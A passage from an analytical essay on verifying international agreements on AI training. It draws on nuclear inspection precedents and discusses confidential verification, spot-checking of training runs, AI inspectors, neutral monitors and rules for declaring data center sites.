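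That record shows that inspections caught cheats, but not whether either side exploited what its inspectors saw. American and Russian planners presumably included the declared bases in their war plans, though they would have included most of them without the treaties, since silos are visible from space. The claim that disclosure was safe has not had its hardest test, because the United States and Russia have never fought a war in which either could use the lists.

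Both countries could accept the risk because a list of bases does not show where all the weapons are at a given moment. Submarines at sea and missiles on mobile launchers could survive an attack on every listed base and destroy the attacker's cities, so even an attacker that knew where every base was would have good reason not to strike.

Russia stopped taking part in New START's inspections and information exchanges in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. President Putin complained that Western countries wanted to inspect bases that Ukraine had attacked with their help. His complaint resembles Iraq's, since in both cases a government asking for access to sites might have been helping someone else attack them. The treaty expired in February 2026, but each side kept what it had learned about the other's bases.

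### India and Pakistan's yearly lists

India and Pakistan use a different arrangement, with no inspectors. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's declared civilian nuclear facilities and to exchange lists of them. They have exchanged the lists directly every January 1 since 1992, and neither government publishes them.

The agreement faced a severe test in May 2025, when the two countries attacked each other with missiles, drones and aircraft for four days. Rumors spread that India had struck a suspected nuclear weapons store in Pakistan's Kirana Hills, but the Indian air force denied it. There was no confirmed attack on a facility covered by the agreement, and the two governments exchanged their lists as usual on January 1, 2026.

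The lists have therefore lasted through more than three decades of hostility and several military crises without leading to a known attack. It is harder to show that the pledge prevented one. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and bombing a reactor could spread radioactive material across the region, so each would have good reason not to attack the other's plants even without an agreement. Their fighting has also been brief and limited since the exchanges began, and a longer war might be different.

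### What separates the cases

The table gives a rough judgment of each case on four conditions that could make disclosure safer or more dangerous.

| Case | Could the state still retaliate if it lost the sites? | Other secrets at risk | Were both sides to open up? | Did the monitoring side seek the government's overthrow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991–1998 | Barely | Many | No | Yes |
| Iran before June 2025 | To a limited extent | Fewer, because military bases stayed closed | No | Disputed |
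| Britain in the 1930s | Doubtful | Many | Yes | No |
| Soviet Union in 1955 | Doubtful | Many | Yes | Not openly |
| INF Treaty | Yes | Few, after the redesign | Yes | No |
| START and New START | Yes | Some, but inspections were narrow | Yes | No |
| India and Pakistan | Yes | Few, because nobody inspects | Yes | No |

Reciprocity was not enough to secure agreement. Eisenhower offered to open American skies as well, and other countries would have faced the same inspectors as Britain, but both proposals failed. Good relations were not necessary either, since India and Pakistan have remained enemies throughout their agreement.

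The ability to retaliate and the number of other secrets at risk better explain which states agreed to disclose. The United States, the Soviet Union, India and Pakistan all had nuclear forces that could answer an attack, and their disclosures revealed little about how to disable those forces. In 1955, by contrast, Britain and the Soviet Union feared that openness would expose a broader military weakness.

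The monitor's aims matter most after inspectors arrive. The United States wanted Saddam gone, so details of his guards and his government's radio traffic were useful to it even if they were unrelated to weapons. A monitor that only wants an agreement to work has less use for such information, and loses more if the other side catches it spying and closes its sites.

Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of these conditions reliably, because the safer cases tend to have several at once. The states in the successful cases also chose to disclose, presumably because they thought it safe, whereas Iraq had lost a war and had little choice. State Department spokesman James Rubin, answering questions from Gellman, argued that Iraq was no precedent for other countries because their arms control arrangements are voluntary. The argument is convenient for the government accused of spying, but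 it has some merit. It also means that the good record of voluntary agreements does not show what would happen if a powerful country pressed a weaker one to open its data centers.

### Which cases AI most resembles

Baker used the history of nuclear monitoring to judge whether states could verify an agreement on training large AI models. For each likely obstacle, he looked for a monitoring system that states had adopted and used successfully despite a similar or greater difficulty. One obstacle was the secrecy of data center locations. Nearly every country has agreed to disclose where its nuclear energy facilities are, and the superpowers even shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Baker therefore thinks states could manage the risk of disclosing where their data centers are.

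The precedent shows that governments will disclose sensitive locations, but doing so may be less safe for AI, because a data center cannot move out of reach as a submarine can. If an attacker destroyed every data center on a complete list, the country would lose most of its frontier computing capacity.

The United States and China could still retaliate with other forces, including nuclear weapons. In this respect their data centers resemble Indian and Pakistani nuclear plants, which are also valuable, immobile and without defenses of their own. But neither India nor Pakistan expects the other's power stations to produce a decisive weapon within months, so neither has the motive to attack that underlies Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Destroying a data center also would not spread radiation, as destroying a nuclear plant could. A country without nuclear weapons would have even less protection.

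Inspections of AI data centers would most resemble those in Iraq where the data centers also hold military or intelligence secrets, or where one government wants to bring down the other. Perkovich writes that leaders in Beijing and Moscow fear the United States wants to change their regimes, and China's foreign ministry has accused Washington of instigating "color revolutions" abroad. The United States does not have a policy of overthrowing China's government, as it did with Saddam's. But if Chinese leaders believe it does, they will see an inspector in a data center much as Saddam saw inspectors in Iraq, and Washington may take their refusal to allow inspections as a sign of guilt.

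The problem Gellman describes with the relay stations could also arise in AI. Iraq agreed to equipment that sent camera pictures to Baghdad, and American technicians reportedly built antennas for spying into it. Monitoring devices on AI chips or in a data center's network would be even better placed to spy, and possibly to sabotage the machines. An owner would want to examine such a device closely before installing it, while the monitor would want to be sure that the owner had not altered it. Ekéus's doubts show why the owner's inspection may not settle the matter, since the Iraqis had possession of the relay stations and apparently never found the antennas.

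The INF negotiations are more encouraging. They succeeded once the two sides worked out what inspectors needed to see and dropped most other access. Baker recommends developing ways to inspect AI chips that protect the owner's data, and starting with a limited monitoring system that governments can expand later. Each of the strongest nuclear monitoring systems followed a weaker one, and the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for the long-range missiles that mattered more. Baker warned in 2023 that governments might not tolerate costly verification because AI security was a low priority. That is less of an obstacle now that presidents discuss AI security at summits.

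India and Pakistan's list and pledge would be simpler to copy. Two governments could privately exchange lists of their large data centers and promise not to attack them. But under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state has to be able to threaten a project it considers dangerous, so the promise might have to cover only sites that stayed within agreed limits. The promise would also be easier to break secretly. Pakistan would know at once if India bombed one of its reactors, but the owner of a data center might take months to discover that a rival had been corrupting its training runs.

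## Verifying compliance while revealing fewer targets and secrets

India and Pakistan can exchange lists of nuclear plants without admitting inspectors because their pledge concerns only the plants themselves. An agreement about how states train AI would have to cover what the chips compute, which includes developers' most valuable secrets. Confidential verification is meant to show the monitoring state whether its rival complies and almost nothing else. Separate rules on what a state declares about its sites, when, and to whom could limit what an attacker learns about where to strike.

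### What monitoring could reveal about algorithms

Monitoring a training run could expose the developer's training methods, such as how it rewards good answers or keeps thousands of chips busy at once. It could also expose the model's design, training data, and weights.

These secrets vary greatly in size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a yes-or-no verdict carries one bit of information, while a copy of a large model's weights might take terabytes. A report of a few kilobytes, roughly a page of text, can't contain the weights but could contain an algorithm or a small sample of the data. Limiting the size of inspectors' reports therefore protects weights easily, but protects methods only if the limit is very strict.

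Secrets can also leak if inspectors remember code they have read, employees say too much in an interview, or monitoring equipment records more than the two sides agreed. Physical access is itself a risk. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) describes this risk in commercial data centers where several companies rent space in the same building. A technician with regular access could plant a listening device near a competitor's servers or swap in an altered part. Such buildings hold about a fifth of the world's computing capacity, so an inspector visiting one company's machines could often reach another's.

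### What a six-month lead is worth

Better algorithms let a developer get the same result from less compute, so the value of stolen methods can be expressed as extra compute. If algorithms improve by a factor of g each year, a lead of m months is worth:

g^(m ÷ 12) times the compute

With threefold improvement a year, a six-month lead is worth about 1.7 times the compute. With sixfold improvement, it is worth about 2.4 times.

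In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3. A six-month lead would then be equivalent to having 1.3 to 2.3 times as much compute. The estimate used models released up to 2023, so the current rate could lie outside that range.

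Suppose a laggard has the equivalent of a million H100s and copies everything the leader discovered in the last six months. At a threefold improvement a year, it can now do what would otherwise have taken 1.7 million H100s. At $30,000 per chip, a 2023 price, the extra 700,000 would have cost about $21 billion, not counting buildings or power.

That is the value of the whole lead. A single leaked method would usually be worth only part of it, and the laggard would need engineers who could make it work. The benefit is also temporary, because the laggard would have found many of the methods itself within six months.

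In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring hurts the monitored state by improving its rival's prospects in a conflict. But a rival that copies an algorithm benefits even if the two states never fight. A state leading in AI could therefore refuse inspections for commercial reasons alone, even if it didn't fear an attack.

### One training run, from declaration to verdict

Suppose states A and B have agreed not to train large models on data about biological weapons, and to give every large model a safety test before release. A developer in B plans a run on 20,000 chips that will last 90 days. Using methods from *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, A could check the run as follows:

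1. The developer declares the run. It records the code, the data, the number of chips and the expected length, but keeps the files on its own machines.
2. It commits to this record. Software turns each file into a short string of characters called a hash, and the developer gives A the hashes. A can't reconstruct a file from its hash, but if the developer changes the file later, the hash will no longer match.
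3. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model, called a checkpoint, and gives A its hash. Meters record how much power the chips draw.
4. A picks some stretches of the run at random. A secure group of computers repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next and compares the result with the developer's record.
5. The same computers search the data for banned material and give the finished model its safety test.
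6. A receives a single word, "pass" or "fail."

Both sides have to trust the computers that do the checking. A supplies and operates them, so B can't rig the result. B controls the room around them, blocks outside connections and radio signals, and searches people as they leave, so A can't remove the files.

Spot checks work well against large-scale cheating. If the run has 1,000 stretches, the developer has faked 50 of them, and A repeats 50 chosen at random, A has about a 93% chance of picking at least one fake. But the developer might be able to join the records of two genuine runs, leaving only one false stretch, at the join, which A would have a 5% chance of picking. A would also need tests that need less computing and could be applied to every stretch, such as a search for sudden jumps in the weights. The two sides would also have to draw the starting weights and the order of the data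 from a random source they could both check, which makes a convincing fake much harder to prepare.

A also has to rule out a second, secret run on the same chips. Over 90 days, 20,000 chips provide 43.2 million chip-hours. If the declared work accounts for 40 million, the remaining 3.2 million could keep about 1,500 chips running in secret the whole time. Real measurements are less exact. Depending on the job, a chip may use less than 1% of its theoretical capacity or around 90%, so a power meter alone doesn't show how much computing took place.

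Verifying some rules requires much less intrusion. To check a limit on the total compute a state owns, A only has to know that there are no undeclared chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes another option, in which a site divides its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group but only a slow connection to the outside. The chips can still run models for users, but they can't efficiently join a large training run, and inspectors don't have to read any code. A leader with many algorithms to protect might prefer blunt rules like these, although they would also prevent harmless training at the sites they cover.

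### How ready the methods are

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concluded in November 2024 that the vast majority of the methods it examined needed years of research and development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, expects that states could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. The table combines their assessments.

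| Method | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Feasible now | Governments have to grant access |
| Whistleblower programs and staff interviews | Feasible with little preparation | A small, loyal team may keep a secret |
| Chips that report their own location | At least two years away | Someone who extracts a chip's secret key can fake its location |
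| A secure processor fitted beside each existing AI chip | One to two years to develop, then about a year to produce and install | Each side must rule out hidden functions |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Still needs research and jointly secured computers | Code or data designed to fool the check |
| Devices that record traffic between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | One device could fill a one-terabyte drive within ten seconds |

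The time estimates presumably run from the start of a serious effort, but in early 2025 most of these problems were receiving little or no work. One grant program for secure processors gave out $4.1 million in 2024.

Several AI chips already offer one of the building blocks, Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data without showing it to each other. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot to run safety tests with Anthropic. But hardware security features have a mixed record, even though the attackers they usually face are far less dangerous than a state's hackers would be. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. Designers often can't repair a flaw in a chip once it leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

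*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is hopeful about verification because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Physical access is available now, which helps a state that wants assurance quickly, but it also reveals more to visitors than other methods do.

Interviews would reveal less if the two sides agreed on the questions in advance. B's employees could make regular visits of equal length to an office that A secures, so that B could not tell who had reported a violation. Many people would know something; Google DeepMind's paper on its Gemini models, for example, lists 1,254 contributors. The number of people involved could fall as AI takes over more of the work.

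### AI systems as inspectors

The checker, whether a person or a program, also has to judge code and data that nobody has seen before. A fixed program can apply simple rules, but its designers have to anticipate every way of cheating. A human expert can investigate anything odd but will remember the code afterwards.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that AI inspectors could analyze a project's code and commands on site. They call the idea "speculative but increasingly plausible" and think human inspectors would be less suitable because they may accidentally learn or leak secrets. Operators could also erase an AI inspector's memory after each visit, although *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says it is unclear when such systems will be capable and reliable enough.

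B has to be sure that the inspector won't pass on secrets, and A has to be sure that it will notice violations, even though B controls everything the inspector reads and could write code to mislead it. Each state would also be suspicious of an inspector trained by the other. B would suspect hidden instructions, and A would suspect leniency.

Two rival states could train an AI inspector together, but neither could confirm how it would behave in every case. The inspector might also need to program about as well as the models it examined. If only the leading state could build such an inspector, the other would have to let its rival's AI read its code.

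States A and B could each supply an inspector, and a project would have to satisfy both. A would no longer have to worry that B's inspector is too lenient, but A's inspector could fail an honest project. The two states would then need a way to settle the dispute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a closer investigation, longer reports from the tests and, if necessary, people reading the code. In an extreme case, A could demand that B switch off its chips during the investigation.

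Most of these steps reveal some confidential information, so a dishonest monitor could learn more by inventing doubts. An agreement would need to limit the number of challenges or penalize those that uncover no violation.

### A neutral monitor

B may find it easier to trust an international body than A's officials, since the body has less reason to steal B's methods or damage its equipment. But a new body would take time to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major power. If A supplied the body with intelligence, A might expect something in return, as the United States did in Iraq.

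One compromise in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is for country A's verification office to hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews when it checks country B's compliance. B would face fewer of A's officials, but the interviewers would still answer to A. A neutral body with its own inspectors would protect B better. A could still demand a say in which tests the body ran, but it would not see detailed results.

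### Rules about what a state declares

Confidential verification hides what a site is doing. Hiding where a site is, or when it matters most, requires different rules, and each of these rules makes something harder for A to check.

B could declare its total compute without giving addresses, which would protect small sites that nobody has found. But A can't count chips at sites it doesn't know about, so it would have to compare B's figure with production and sales records. This may be feasible for new chips, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. But millions of older chips are already in use, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reported no known central record of them in 2024.

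Disclosing a ceiling, such as "no more than 1.5 million H100s," instead of an exact total would make it harder for an attacker to work out how many chips it had left to find. But a high ceiling would leave room for a secret project.

Chips that report their own location could eventually show that they were still in B's territory without identifying the building. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay would put an upper limit on its distance from each server. If a server got an answer within ten milliseconds of sending its signal, the chip would have to be within 1,500 kilometers of that server, since no signal travels faster than light.

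If B does provide addresses, giving them only to A still reveals them to the state B probably fears most. If a neutral body holds the list instead, A cannot compare it with its own intelligence. The body could allow some comparison by telling A whether a particular building was on the list, but every "yes" would confirm a target, so the body would have to limit how many questions A could ask.

Schedules are easier to protect, because B could give A a hash of its schedule at the start of a run and the schedule itself afterwards, when it is of little use to an attacker. The hash would stop B from rewriting the record, but A would see the schedule too late to prevent a prohibited run. A monthly verdict that no such run was under way would reduce that delay without revealing any dates.

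B could also keep its list of sites secret and reveal an entry only when A challenged it. For each site, B would combine the address with a long random number and give A the hash. The random number would stop A from hashing the address of every suspicious building and looking for a match. If A later found a data center it hadn't known about, B would have to produce the matching entry or admit that it had left the site out.

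Sealing protects addresses until A has found them anyway, but B could run a secret project at a sealed site and reveal the entry only after A discovered the building. To guard against this, a neutral body could routinely check sealed sites, or the two states could open some entries at random. If B had 20 sealed sites and opened two new ones each year, any given site would have a 50% chance of being opened within five years, but B would have revealed ten addresses by then.

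Keeping AI sites away from military bases removes an innocent reason for B to turn inspectors away. In 2024, the United States was worried enough about surveillance to shut down a Chinese-owned data facility near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming, as Shah and Feldman recount. However, if inspectors may visit only civilian sites, a military base becomes a good place to hide chips. A would need some way to challenge activity there, perhaps through a narrow inspection of power and cooling equipment.

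### Five declared sites and a suspected sixth

To see how these rules might work together, suppose B has five large sites with a million H100s in total. A's satellites have photographed all five. Sales records suggest B has bought 1.1 million H100s, and A suspects that some of the missing 100,000 are in a warehouse with an unusually large power connection.

B gives a neutral body the addresses of its five sites and the number of chips at each. None of the sites is on a military base. The body installs the same checking equipment at all five, because equipment at only one would show A where B trains its best models. Each month the body tells A whether B has complied.

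| What A wants to know | If B disclosed everything | Under these rules |
|---|---|---|
| Where the five sites are | Yes | Yes, from its own satellites |
| Which site trains the best models | Yes | No |
| When the next large run will take place | Yes | Only after the run |
| How B trains its models | Probably | No, unless the safeguards fail |
| Whether the five sites comply | Yes | Yes, if it trusts the neutral body |
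| Whether there is a sixth site | No, if B lied | Not without further investigation |

The rules would help B in a war over something other than AI. If half of B's frontier training takes place at one of the five sites, hiding which one reduces the share A can expect to destroy in a single strike from half to a fifth. The advantage shrinks if one site is much larger than the rest, since A would probably guess correctly.

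The warehouse is harder to deal with. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten ways of detecting violations by whose cooperation they need. A can start with those that don't need B's cooperation, including thermal images, estimates of electricity use, customs data, financial records and whistleblowers. B could evade some of them, for example by pumping its waste heat into a large body of water or putting the data center inside a power plant. The missing chips might also have an innocent explanation, since some could be spares and small companies could have bought others.

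A now needs B's cooperation. Under the earlier formula, a rival attacks if s × p × L is greater than C, where L is 100 and C is 5. Suppose A thinks there is a 40% chance that the warehouse hides a dangerous project and a 40% chance that an attack would destroy it. Then s × p × L is 16, which is greater than 5, so A attacks.

Suppose the neutral body inspects the warehouse first. Its inspectors would find a dangerous project nine times out of ten if one were there, and they find nothing. A's estimate of the danger falls from 40% to about 6%. If A hears only the verdict, its chance of destroying the building stays at 40%, the result is 2.5, and it leaves the warehouse alone. If A's own officers had carried out the inspection and learned enough to double that chance, the result would be 5, the point at which A is undecided. Whether an inspection settles the matter can therefore depend on who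 carries it out.

B might refuse. If a guilty state would refuse 90% of the time and an innocent one 30% of the time, a refusal raises A's estimate that B is guilty from 40% to 67%. If B's AI sites were well away from its other secrets, an innocent state might refuse only 5% of the time, and a refusal would raise the estimate to 92%. Separating AI sites from other secrets therefore makes it easier for an innocent state to cooperate and makes a refusal stronger evidence of guilt.

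The warehouse also determines how much the checks at the other five sites are worth. As *Verifying International Agreements on AI* explains, a state that wants to cheat will do it where it is least likely to get caught. If A would detect 95% of violations at the declared sites but only 50% at hidden ones, B would cheat at a hidden one. Better spot checks at the five known sites would then add almost nothing, and A would do better to spend its money on finding the missing chips.

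### What confidentiality cannot protect

If A decided to attack, it could still hit all five declared sites. Confidential verification might have kept B's algorithms and weights secret for years, and the monthly verdicts might have removed A's fear of what B was building, but neither would make the sites harder to destroy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that an adversary could use a list of sites to choose military targets. It suggests deterrence and shielding as remedies, which have to come from outside the verification system.

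Some verification measures could make an attack more damaging. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favors moving AI chips into fewer facilities because inspectors could monitor them more easily, but an attack on one facility would then destroy more chips. Chips that stop working without a regulator's approval would create another risk, because anyone who gained control of the approvals could disable the chips without a physical attack. Requiring several parties to agree before a shutdown would lower that risk.

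B could protect itself better by keeping spare capacity in places A doesn't know about. But A couldn't tell an undeclared reserve from the secret project it fears, so a complete declaration would have to include the reserve.
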